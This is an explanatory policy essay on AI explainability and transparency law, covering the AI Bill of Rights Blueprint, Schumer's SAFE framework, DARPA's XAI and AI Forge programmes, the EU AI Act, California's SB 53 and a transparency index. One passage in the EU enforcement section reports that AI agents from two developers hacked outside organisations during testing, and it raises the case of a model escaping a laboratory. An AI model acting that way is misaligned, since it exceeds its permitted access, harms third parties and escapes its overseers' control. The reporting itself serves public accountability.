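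### Records instead of mechanisms

Another reply is that the law has never required an explanation of a model's internal mechanism. No judge has demanded to know which features were active, and good records may give people more of what they need. The case for records is strongest for agents, which take several steps before they reach a result. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026), a review of the risks of such systems, lists audit trail gaps that prevent later investigation among the ways agents fail. It gives a loan decision that nobody can audit as an example of a transparency failure.

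Suppose the retailer's model could also search the web. A log of its tool calls, the requests it sends to other software, might show that it looked up "Lena Brandt" and opened a news report about a different Lena Brandt who had been convicted of fraud. She could correct that mistake in one letter, and a trace of the model's internal features would not help her more. If a recruiter had to approve the rejections, the log might show that he approved all 220 in four minutes. She could then argue that his involvement was only symbolic, as the Amsterdam court found in the Uber case. Syed and colleagues list this kind of approval fatigue as a weakness of systems that depend on human sign-off.

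Records cost little to keep, and a court can check them, but they would not have shown Brandt how her career gap affected her score. The log would show that the model received her CV and the job description and returned 61, but not why. The Court of Justice required an account of the procedure and the principles that a company applied. The reply is therefore right that she has no claim to a circuit diagram, but it is wrong if it means that the retailer need only disclose the inputs. Records and reruns together come closest to what the Court described. The reruns depend on the records, because nobody can repeat a decision without the exact prompt and model version.

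### Impossible, not yet possible and not offered

Critics who say that nobody can explain frontier models tend to treat three different obstacles as one. Some explanations are impossible in principle. A complete account of billions of calculations would be too long for Brandt to read, and any shorter account would leave something out. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that, if a model is flexible enough, she cannot reliably use a common class of attributions to predict what a change to her CV would do. And if several mechanisms pass every available test, repeating those tests will not identify the right one, although stricter tests might. Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic quoted in Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown*, has raised the possibility that much of a network is "effectively unobservable dark matter". That is a conjecture, and the law does not require anyone to observe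 the whole network.

Researchers cannot yet reliably trace a whole decision, but there is now some reason to hope that they will. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the American start-up Goodfire, argued that the neurons of language models are much easier to read than researchers had believed. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, he had interpreted 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL, an early model, in 2023. With newer AI tools, he now estimates from a random sample of 500 that about 70% have one main meaning. He puts the figure near 90% for a larger and more recent model, but the blogger thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, points out that this is not a like-for-like comparison with the 1.7%. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind doubts that anyone could guarantee a complete picture, because neurons may do something different in combination. Knowing what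 most neurons respond to would greatly help researchers, but it would not by itself show which neurons lowered Brandt's score.

Employers could already offer Brandt what she needs most, but they seldom do. The retailer could save the prompt, model version and settings for each decision, and rerun the CV of anyone who asks with a fixed set of alterations. The provider could keep old versions of its models available to courts for a few years, or let a court's expert run them. Submitting ten versions of Brandt's CV 20 times each would take 200 runs, fewer than the retailer needed to screen its 240 applicants. But neither the GDPR nor the AI Act prescribes which alterations to try or how many runs to make, so a retailer that sends her the model's own sentence about suppliers may never learn that it was wrong.

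## The Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights and the SAFE Innovation Framework

US federal law requires lenders to give reasons for refusing credit, but job applicants and benefit claimants have no general right to an explanation of an automated decision. Two political documents proposed to go further. In October 2022 the White House published the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a set of principles for automated systems. In June 2023 Chuck Schumer, the New York Democrat who then led the Senate, announced the SAFE Innovation Framework, his plan for AI legislation. The Blueprint addressed software that makes decisions about people, while Schumer was thinking mainly of chatbots, so the two proposals called for different kinds of explanation.

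### What the Blueprint offered

The Blueprint's five principles cover safety, discrimination, data privacy, notice and explanation, and access to a human alternative. Ben Winters, a lawyer at the Electronic Privacy Information Center, lists them in *AI Bill of Rights Provides Actionable Instructions for Companies, Agencies, and Legislators* (2022). He also quotes the disclaimer that the Blueprint does not "create any legal right, benefit, or defense" that anyone could enforce.

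Under the fourth principle of the White House's Blueprint, *Notice and Explanation*, people should know that a system is in use, who is responsible for it, and how and why it contributed to an outcome that affects them, even if it was only one input among several. That would cover the applicant whom a recruiter rejected partly because of her score of 41. Under Article 86 of the EU AI Act, it could be disputed whether the recruiter made the decision "on the basis of" that score.

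Explanations should be "technically valid, meaningful and useful" to the person affected and to the staff who operate the system. To be valid, an explanation must accurately reflect the factors that led to the particular decision. The organisation may simplify it only in a scientifically defensible way, and should state a margin of error where appropriate. A lender that estimates Shapley values might then have to write that income accounted for between 30% and 40% of the difference in risk, which is more detail than Regulation B requires.

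How useful an explanation is depends on what the person wants to do with it, so someone preparing an appeal may need a different explanation from someone who is just curious. The officials accept any form of explanation that helps the recipient understand what she needs to for her purpose, so reruns of Lena Brandt's CV would qualify. The explanation should arrive with the decision or soon afterwards, and organisations should test whether real people can read it and act on it.

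The standard is much stricter where the consequences are serious, as in criminal justice. The organisation should be able to explain the system's full behaviour in advance, and "only fully transparent models should be used". This is close to Cynthia Rudin's position. The standard would have ruled out COMPAS as long as Northpointe kept the weights secret, and it would rule out any large language model.

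The White House gave four examples of what goes wrong without explanations:

- An older client with disabilities lost home care funded by Medicaid, the public health programme for people on low incomes. Her lawyer learned only from a witness in court that the state had adopted a new algorithm.
- Officials opened a child welfare investigation after an algorithm assessed a parent who did not know that it was collecting data.
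- A policing system put people on a watch list for gun violence without explaining how it had chosen them.
- A benefits system denied people money because of data entry errors and other flaws, which came to light only after someone demanded an explanation and got one.

In all four, software helped decide something about a particular person. Chatbots do not appear, and OpenAI did not release ChatGPT until the end of the following month.

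According to the White House's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022), notice may not be appropriate in law enforcement if it would expose sources or methods, and the principles may not suit some government missions at all. A police force could have relied on the law enforcement exception to keep the watch list secret.

Researchers at Harvard and Brown still thought the principles were worth putting into practice. *Operationalizing the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (Oesterling, Bhalla and colleagues, 2024) makes recommendations for practitioners, researchers and policy makers. But the Biden administration left office in January 2025, and the Blueprint is now in an archive of the administration's website, under a banner labelled "frozen in time". Nobody lost a legal claim, because the Blueprint had created none. The lending laws that the officials held up as a model still apply.

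### What Schumer asked of chatbots

Schumer presented his framework on 21 June 2023 at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank (transcript in CSIS, 2023). The four goals behind the name SAFE are security, accountability, protecting the foundations of democracy, and explainability. He called explainability one of the thorniest issues and perhaps the most important.

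In his prepared remarks, published by Senate Democrats as *Majority Leader Schumer Delivers Remarks To Launch SAFE Innovation Framework*, Schumer said that users should be able to find out where an AI system's answer came from and why the system chose it over other possible answers. He said the explanation should be simple enough for all users to understand.

He acknowledged that "even the experts don't always know why these algorithms produce the answers they do." He said no everyday user would understand the algorithms, and he opposed forcing companies to reveal them because that would expose valuable intellectual property to America's adversaries. He wanted Congress to require companies to develop a system that tells users in plain terms why they got an answer. He left the design to the companies and other experts, and asked them for a fair solution that Congress could use.

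Schumer was therefore asking the companies to invent what Congress would then require of them. He also did not explain how outsiders could check a system's explanations if its algorithms stayed secret.

Suppose a state's computer program cuts a disabled woman's home care from 40 hours a week to 28. She asks a chatbot how long she has to appeal, and it answers 30 days. The cut and the chatbot's answer call for different kinds of explanation.

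She needs to know which facts about her the program used to cut her hours and what would have kept her at 40. She may find that someone recorded that she can bathe without help. Citing the state's care manual would not be enough, because the program may have applied it to the wrong facts. There are few possible outcomes, the inputs are on file, and the agency can rerun the program.

She can check the 30-day deadline in a minute if the chatbot links to the state's page on appeals. The chatbot might have produced the number from memory and found the page afterwards, but that doesn't matter to her as long as the page is genuine and gives the same deadline. The half of Schumer's demand that concerns the source of an answer is therefore fairly easy to meet for factual questions.

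The other half, explaining why the model chose one answer over another, is much harder. A developer could report that the model gave "30" a probability of 80% and "60" a probability of 15%, but this would restate the model's preference without explaining it. If she had asked for a letter of appeal instead, the model could have written countless other letters, with no obvious one to compare with its choice. The Blueprint's explanations are meant to help people contest a decision, whereas Schumer's are mostly meant to help them decide whether to trust an answer, which they can often do better by checking the answer itself.

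### From the Senate forum to the roadmap

Schumer had promised a series of forums at which experts would advise senators. The seventh, a three-hour session on 29 November 2023, covered transparency, explainability, intellectual property and copyright. Axios' *Next Senate AI forum will focus on IP and copyright* (2023) reported that Schumer's office divided these topics into "two buckets", one of which held explainability and transparency.

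Schumer held the session behind closed doors but published the participants' position papers. According to WRAL TechWire's *AI safety is imperative* (2023), the speakers included Rudin and Mike Capps, the head of the AI company Howso. The participants understood the subject very differently. Nicol Turner Lee of the Brookings Institution wrote in its *Making AI more explainable to protect the public* about people who need to understand how AI affects their eligibility for mortgages, jobs and college places. OpenMined's *Written Statement for the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum* was about letting outside parties verify that AI systems are safe.

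Schumer changed his position during the afternoon. In *Senator Schumer Opening Statement* (2023), he repeated that "at its core, explainability is about transparency" and spoke again of users who want to know where an answer came from. In *Senator Schumer Closing Statement* (2023), he separated the two. Transparency meant stronger disclosure requirements, while explainability meant understanding why systems produce their answers, "especially in high-impact areas like finance, health care, and criminal justice", which are also the Blueprint's areas. In both statements, he wanted companies to lead the way.

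On 15 May 2024 the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group, made up of Schumer, Mike Rounds, Martin Heinrich and Todd Young, published its conclusions in a roadmap, *Driving U.S. Innovation in Artificial Intelligence*. The senators proposed spending at least 32 billion dollars a year on AI innovation outside defence, with some of it going to explainability research. They were far more tentative about a legal requirement, encouraging committees to review guidance from federal agencies and to "explore if and when an explainability requirement may be necessary". Eleven months earlier, Schumer had said that Congress needed to require companies to explain their systems' answers.

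The roadmap has a section with "explainability" in its title, but none of the section's recommendations would help a user find out why a chatbot gave an answer. They cover topics such as when companies should disclose that a product uses AI, what data developers train on, and how to label synthetic images. The senators came closest to the Blueprint in a passage on high-impact uses. They wrote that an opaque system "may be unacceptable" where existing law requires a clear understanding of how the system works, and that regulators should be able to get the information they need to enforce the law.

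This retreat is understandable. The senators had heard from more than 150 experts, and a requirement that no company could meet would have been a poor basis for bipartisan legislation. But the retreat also made the roadmap easy to criticise. IAPP's *U.S. Senate AI working group releases roadmap* noted its "minimal calls for explicit guardrails", and the title of Miller and Hendrix (2024), *US Senate AI Report Meets Mostly Disappointment, Condemnation*, summarises the wider reception. ML Strategies, a law firm affiliate, thought comprehensive legislation unlikely in that Congress, which ended in January 2025 without passing any.

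### DARPA's Explainable AI programme

The government was funding research on explanations long before Schumer's speech. The Blueprint cited the Explainable AI (XAI) programme of the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the American military. DARPA drew up the programme in 2015 and ran it from 2017 to 2021, according to XAITK, a website for the software that came out of it.

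David Gunning, who started DARPA's explainable AI programme, and David Aha of the Naval Research Laboratory described it at its halfway point in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*. They wrote that it was meant for people who rely on AI in their work, such as an intelligence analyst who has to decide which of its alerts to pursue. DARPA chose the word "explainable" over "interpretable" or "transparent" because it wanted explanations that work for human beings, and it hired a separate team to study the psychology of explanation. Older rule-based systems had fallen short because a summary of their inner workings did not explain enough to users.

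Eleven teams built explainable systems in three ways. Some modified neural networks to learn more understandable features, some used models with a clearer structure, and others probed an opaque model from outside, as LIME does. Gunning and Aha assumed that the most accurate methods tend to be the least explainable. Rudin disputes this for data like the entries on a loan form.

The programme's tests were more demanding than most research on explanations. People did a task with a system that explained itself, with the same system giving partial or no explanations, and with a conventional opaque system. The researchers could then measure whether the explanations helped people do the task, predict the system's behaviour and trust it to the right extent, and whether people liked them.

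About 12,700 people took part in these studies, according to *Explainable AI (XAI)*, a set of slides by Matt Turek of DARPA that looks back on the programme. Users preferred systems that explained their decisions, but explanations improved their work only if the task was hard enough for help to matter, and the effort of interpreting an explanation could make people do worse. Explanations were most valuable when the AI was wrong, which is encouraging because catching errors is the main reason to want them. However, some 10,800 of the participants worked unsupervised, for example on a website for paid online tasks, and analysts under pressure might behave differently.

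Researchers at Berkeley used an explanation method to check whether an image classifier was using the right part of a picture, and raised its accuracy from 82.3% to 85.0% on birds and from 87.5% to 88.9% on aircraft. A team from Rutgers University and GE Healthcare explained a program that detects collapsed lungs by showing radiologists similar cases. The radiologists became better at predicting the program's answer than at identifying the condition. That is useful for deciding when to overrule the program, but it also means an explanation can teach people about a model without improving their diagnoses.

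Druce, Niehaus and colleagues (2021), who worked on one of the teams, concluded that explanations have to be closely tailored to the situation. They also thought it impossible to understand directly how a reasonably complex agent gets from its observations to its actions. The programme developed a range of methods and a good way to test them, but it ended before chatbots became common and did not produce an explanation system that later politicians could simply require.

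### Interpretability in the AI Action Plan

In July 2025 the Trump administration published *America's AI Action Plan*, which includes a section called "Invest in AI Interpretability, Control, and Robustness Breakthroughs". Its opening, quoted in Insurance Journal (2025), describes how poorly people understand the inner workings of frontier systems. Schumer had made much the same admission, but the plan gave a new reason for acting. In the summary by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the reason is that unpredictable systems are hard to use in high-stakes national security work.

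The plan called for a DARPA-led programme, together with the National Science Foundation (NSF) and the government's AI standards centre, CAISI. IAPS, an AI policy think tank, welcomed this and the promise to include interpretability in the national research strategy. The Federation of American Scientists wanted the government to go further and favour interpretable AI when it buys systems for high-stakes uses, which would put into practice some of what the Blueprint had asked for as a principle. In Brookings' *What to make of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan*, Raj Korpan objected that the administration was gutting the NSF while assigning it much of the work. AEI's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) described interpretability as one of the remaining gaps that might need more federal involvement. A House subcommittee held a hearing on the plan on 14 January 2026, and the House Science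 Committee's *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026) states that the hearing would inform legislation to renew the National AI Initiative Act.

DARPA and the NSF announced the AI Forge programme on 1 June 2026. It gives university teams access to frontier models and computing power. DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026), its list of research challenges, draws on a January workshop with eight frontier AI companies and officials from more than 15 defence and intelligence agencies. DARPA wants methods that identify which internal mechanisms cause a decision, since most current methods show only that a feature mattered. Other challenges include explaining why an agent took a whole series of actions, and tracing failures that emerge only after many steps, which outsiders would have to do from records without seeing inside the model.

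DARPA says that "interpretability methods do not currently scale" and warns that automating explanations could produce "fluent but unfaithful narratives" that people trust too much.

Funding so far looks modest, at 750,000 to 3 million dollars per project according to Griffin (2026), *DARPA and NSF Just Launched AI Forge*, a post on a grants website. In late August 2026, GovSignals' *About AI Forge*, on the site that hosts the research forum, reported 129 participating institutions but no active projects or published results. The first cycle of applications has since closed. For the second, GovSignals lists two interpretability challenges, down from five. They are to predict emerging failures and to establish what caused them.

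### Whether the demand was a mistake

Critics can fairly say that Schumer asked for the impossible. He wanted users to learn why a model chose one answer over another, which nobody could tell them in 2023. Even with full access to a small model, Anthropic's researchers could later trace only some of its answers. A law worded like his speech might also have done harm. Companies could have complied by having the chatbot write a simple, understandable reason after each answer, and a very large number of users, without access to the algorithms, could not have told whether those reasons were true.

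The objection is much weaker against the Blueprint. Several of its demands need no research, such as telling people that a program is in use and naming who is responsible. The benefits system in its fourth example was explained after somebody insisted, and the explanation exposed errors that had cost people money. Where a model is too complicated to explain and the stakes are high, the Blueprint calls for using another model. An agency can do that, though it may dislike doing so because it reduces accuracy or costs money.

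Defenders of the political demand for explainability argue that it set a goal and that money and attention followed. The evidence for attention is good. A Senate majority leader made explainability one of four national goals, and senators spent part of an afternoon discussing it with people like Rudin. The evidence for money is weaker. DARPA had planned its first programme seven years before the Blueprint, and the Action Plan justified the second by military needs. The roadmap did endorse funding for explainability research, but the senators' proposal was one of many influences on later budgets, and nothing in the documents connects it to AI Forge.

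The funding has also gone mainly towards helping people who use AI and can refuse its advice, rather than people subject to its decisions. Both DARPA programmes are for analysts, operators and commanders. Some of the results may also help the people affected. If explanations help most when the system is wrong, they could help a caseworker notice that a program has cut someone's home care by mistake. But the client would still depend on the agency to tell her that a program was involved, and that disclosure is a matter of law that needs almost no research funding.

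## What frontier developers must disclose by law

The retailer that rejected Lena Brandt rented its model from another company, which has its own disclosure duties. Laws in force in Europe and California require developers of the most capable models to disclose facts about themselves and their models, such as what data they used for training and how they test for dangerous abilities. None of these laws, which politicians describe as transparency rules, entitles Brandt to learn why the model gave her 61.

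### What the EU requires and who receives it

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks and which other companies build into their products. The models behind chatbots are the best-known examples. The European Commission's *Article 53*, the official text as amended in July 2026, requires the provider of such a model to:

- write technical documentation on how it trained and tested the model, including the results of its evaluations, and give it to the AI Office or national authorities on request
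- give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limits and to meet their own duties under the Act
- adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law
- publish a summary of the content it used for training

Providers have to publish only the training summary. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, it should help people such as copyright holders exercise their rights. A provider that releases a model under a free and open-source licence, with its weights and architecture public, does not have to supply the documentation in the first two points, unless the Act classifies the model as posing systemic risk.

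A voluntary code of practice, which independent experts wrote and the EU published in July 2025, offers providers a way to show that they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral have signed it, according to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). Signing is not conclusive proof of compliance, as the law firm note Crowell & Moring's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Published* points out. The code's transparency chapter includes a form for the documentation, which IBF Solutions' *Model Documentation Form* reproduces. It sorts the information by recipient:

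| Information | Public | Companies building on the model | National authorities | AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary of training content | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Architecture, in about 20 words | No | Yes | On request | On request |
| Intended or prohibited uses | No | Yes | On request | On request |
| Number of parameters | No | A range | A range, on request | Two significant figures, on request |
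| Reasons for key choices in training | No | No | On request | On request |
| Methods for finding bias in the data | No | No | On request | On request |
| Computation used for training | No | No | Order of magnitude, on request | Two significant figures, on request |

Companies that build on the model should receive their share of the information without asking. The authorities must state the purpose of a request, may ask only for what is strictly necessary for their work at the time, and must keep the answers confidential. Providers may publish more than the law requires, and many publish their usage rules.

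The form's suggested lengths add up to about 3,000 words. Article 53 requires the technical documentation to include the results of the provider's tests, but the form has no field for them, so a completed form does not cover everything the AI Office can request.

The field on the form that comes closest to an explanation is a 400-word description of the training process, including what the provider designed the model to optimise for. In the form's sample answer, the provider writes that the model began with random weights, learned to predict the next word, and was then trained further on human preferences. That is true of most chatbots, and it would not help anyone work out why one of them marked Brandt down for a career gap.

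Article 53 might still help her indirectly. The builder of the retailer's screening software is entitled to the information it needs to meet its own duties under the Act. From December 2027, those duties include designing the software so that its users can interpret the output. The builder could argue that it cannot do this without knowing, for example, how much the model's scores for the same CV vary. But the form's fields for builders cover such things as the model's size, intended uses and required hardware, and the provider can invoke trade secrets. Nobody seems to have tested the argument.

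Providers of the most advanced models must also notify the European Commission, assess and reduce risks, test the model by trying to make it misbehave, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack. The Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists the risks, which include chemical and biological incidents, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, threats to fundamental rights and loss of control over AI. A biased hiring tool might count as a threat to fundamental rights, but the duty to assess and reduce risks concerns large-scale harm and would not produce a letter to one applicant.

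### Telling people that they face a machine

Article 50 of the AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, gives "transparency" an even narrower meaning. Companies must tell users of chatbots and other interactive systems that they are dealing with AI, label deepfakes (realistic images, video or audio made or altered with AI), and mark AI-generated content in a way that other software can detect. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) gives the maximum fine as 15 million euros or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

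The duty on chatbots would not have applied to Brandt, because the retailer's software read her CV and never talked to her. If a chatbot had interviewed her, it would have had to tell her that it was not a person, but she would still not have known how it scored her answers. An advantage of Article 50 is that anyone can check compliance with part of it. A customer can open a chatbot and see whether it identifies itself as one, without access to the model or expert help.

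### The first requests for information

The duties in Article 53 began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Since then the AI Office has been able to demand documents, evaluate models itself, order changes and impose fines. AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reported that the office was hiring 38 more people, that it can interview a company's staff, and that the EU can bar a company from its market.

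The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two groups of requests. In the first, the office asked developers of very advanced models about security, independent outside evaluation, and how they monitor a model once it is on the market. The second went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a training summary nor taken part in informal talks with the office. A company risks a fine if it gives incorrect or misleading information, and the AI Office can evaluate the model itself if the company's answers are insufficient.

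The duty to publish summaries was already a year old, so the missing ones are a poor sign. Some of the companies may not have been late, though, because providers have until August 2027 to publish summaries for models that were on the market before August 2025. As Arab 48 noted in October, a request is also not a finding that a company broke the law.

In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the European Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic because their AI agents had hacked outside organisations during testing. Constantin's *'AI must remain under human direction'* (2026) cites Euronews as reporting that both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, but that the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests. Constantin had not verified the report. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge,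 confirmed that the office had sent requests on these subjects but did not name the companies.

Lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these cases, because it exempts research and the models were still in testing. Virkkunen maintains that the rules apply throughout a model's life cycle. If models in testing are exempt, the EU can demand documents about a model on sale but not about one that escapes from a laboratory before release, which would leave a serious gap in the rules on systemic risk.

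As Virkkunen described them, the requests to developers of advanced models cover how the companies secure their models, let outsiders evaluate them and monitor their use, but not why a model chose a given action. That priority is sensible because a company can describe its security today, while researchers still struggle to explain why agents make even simple mistakes.

### California's SB 53

In 2024 the California legislature passed SB 1047, a bill to prevent catastrophes from frontier models, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. He then convened a group of experts, whose report formed the basis for a less strict bill, SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. According to an analysis for the California Assembly, the new bill was "very light-touch" and relied on transparency to ensure safety and accountability. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect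 on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Goodwin (2025).

The main duties fall on large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. Each must write a frontier AI framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, such as help with building weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control of a model. The developer must implement the framework and publish it on its website, according to CalMatters' digest of the bill. Developers must also publish transparency reports.

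Other information goes only to the state. Developers report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services, which also sets up a way for them to submit their assessments of catastrophic risk. SB 53 protects employees who report violations. It also creates civil penalties, according to *California SB 53 September 2025*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws.

An outsider can learn from a framework which dangers the developer has decided to look for and what it has promised to do about them. She could compare it with other developers' frameworks or with its next version, and notice if a promise disappears. She could not tell from the document whether the company kept its promises, or how the model would behave in an untested situation. Brandt would learn nothing about whether the model penalises career gaps, because that is not a catastrophic risk.

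Even when the evidence comes from interpretability research, the public may learn only what the developer did. Readers of Anthropic's safety documents learn that the company looked inside its models, but they cannot repeat the examination.

Newsom presented SB 53 as a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. New York's frontier-model law, the RAISE Act, takes effect in January 2027. Illinois and California adopted audit laws in 2026. AI companies signed an accord at the White House in September 2026, but it is voluntary.

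### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Researchers at Stanford and other universities have measured how much developers disclose since 2023, before most of these laws existed. For the third edition of their index, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, scored 13 companies on 100 indicators. Each indicator is a question about disclosure, and a company earns a point if its public information answers it well enough:

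- 34 cover what went into the model, such as data, paid human work, computing power and energy
- 30 cover the model itself, including its abilities, risks, tests and release
- 36 cover what happens afterwards, including who uses the model, how the company enforces its rules and whether it protects whistleblowers

None of the 100 concerns why a model gave a particular answer. The closest one covers whether users can see the intermediate text a model writes before its answer, and that text often leaves out what influenced the result. The researchers therefore use "transparency" in much the same sense as the legislators.

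The average score was about 41. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. The best-known American developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, were in a middle group of seven that averaged 36. Wan and colleagues suspect that the big companies want to avoid a very low rank but have little reason to aim for a high one.

| Edition | Companies | Average score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
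| 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 |
| 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 |
| 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 |

Companies disclosed least about their training data, the computing power they used, and how people use their models and to what effect. They published many test results, but often too little about their methods for others to repeat the tests. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests, so outsiders could not tell whether a model had solved a problem or had seen it in training.

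The drop from 58 to 41 partly reflects changes to the index. Wan and colleagues rewrote many of the indicators for 2025, and the Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) states that they made several of them harder to meet. They also added four companies, two of which scored lowest. The earlier rise had a similar cause. In 2024 the researchers began asking companies to write reports for the index, and companies used these to publish new information on 16.6 indicators on average.

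Some of the decline came from companies disclosing less. AI21 Labs published the computing power, energy and carbon emissions behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025. The new questions probably don't fully explain why Meta lost 29 points and Mistral 37, since Amazon lost only two and Anthropic five under the same questions.

The researchers also found that scores depend heavily on how much effort a company puts into the exercise. Companies that wrote their own reports scored considerably higher than the six whose information the researchers had to gather themselves. For those six, the researchers used AI agents to help with the search and checked every item by hand. A low score may therefore mean that the researchers missed information a company had published. A high score does not show that a model is safe or that the published information is true.

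The new laws may not raise these scores much. The EU requires providers to publish a summary of training content, which is one of the weakest areas. But they report their computing power and energy use to the authorities, who must keep the figures confidential. The AI Office could therefore know far more about a model than it did in 2025 without the company's score changing.

### Paperwork and outside checks

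Critics of these laws worry that they reward companies for producing documents. Developers write their own frameworks and fill in their own forms, much as Dutch public bodies write their own entries in the Algorithm Register. Vague wording is safer for a company than a precise promise, and someone who reads that a developer "assesses risks before release" cannot tell whether that took two days or two months. According to Mondaq, the Commission has also decided not to audit the content of training summaries, although it can act on complaints, so a summary that left out an embarrassing source could go uncorrected for years.

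Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) scored SB 53 against ten principles and found only partial or vague agreement with them. The score is of little use to readers who do not share those principles, but the analysis also raises the separate question of whether disclosure is an adequate response to catastrophic risk. Disclosure alone does not stop a developer from releasing a dangerous model. Under SB 53, a company with a weak framework could follow it fully, publish everything the law requires and still cause the harm the framework was supposed to prevent.

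Defenders can answer that a published promise gives other people something to enforce. For example, a framework might commit a developer to having outside experts test each new model's ability to attack computer networks. If the company skips the test to meet a launch date, an employee who knows this can point to the commitment it broke instead of complaining only that it was careless, and SB 53 protects her if she reports it. In Europe, staff can report violations securely through an AI Office tool, and the office has a separate channel for companies that build on a model and did not get the information they were entitled to.

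This reply is good, but it works only where the promise is specific. If the framework promises "appropriate testing", the same employee has little to report. The reply also assumes that someone acts on the reports. New York City's experience with hiring audits is a warning, because officials had the documents and still missed most of the problems that the state's auditors later found in them.

The reply about enforcement is stronger. Regulators can already enforce a duty to publish a framework or state a model's training data, since no company can claim that it lacks the science to comply. Companies could make that claim about Schumer's demand that chatbots explain their answers. The AI Office's requests show how enforcement can work. If Euronews is right, the office found the documents that OpenAI and Anthropic volunteered insufficient and then sent formal requests, and it can evaluate the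 models itself if the answers fall short.

Audits could help with the remaining weakness, that the developer reports on itself. An auditor with access to the company's records could check whether the cyber test took place, and one with access to the model could repeat it. An audit's value depends on who chooses and pays the auditor. Some employers who commissioned audits of their hiring tools in New York City declined to post the results, and an audit of a frontier developer would be of little use to outsiders if the developer could also withhold the results.

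None of this gives Brandt a right she can use herself. The AI Office's complaint tool covers AI systems that the office supervises, mainly those that a model's own developer sells. She would therefore have to take a complaint about the retailer's software to a national authority. She is more likely to benefit if an inspector uses the disclosed information to choose which models to test with pairs of CVs.
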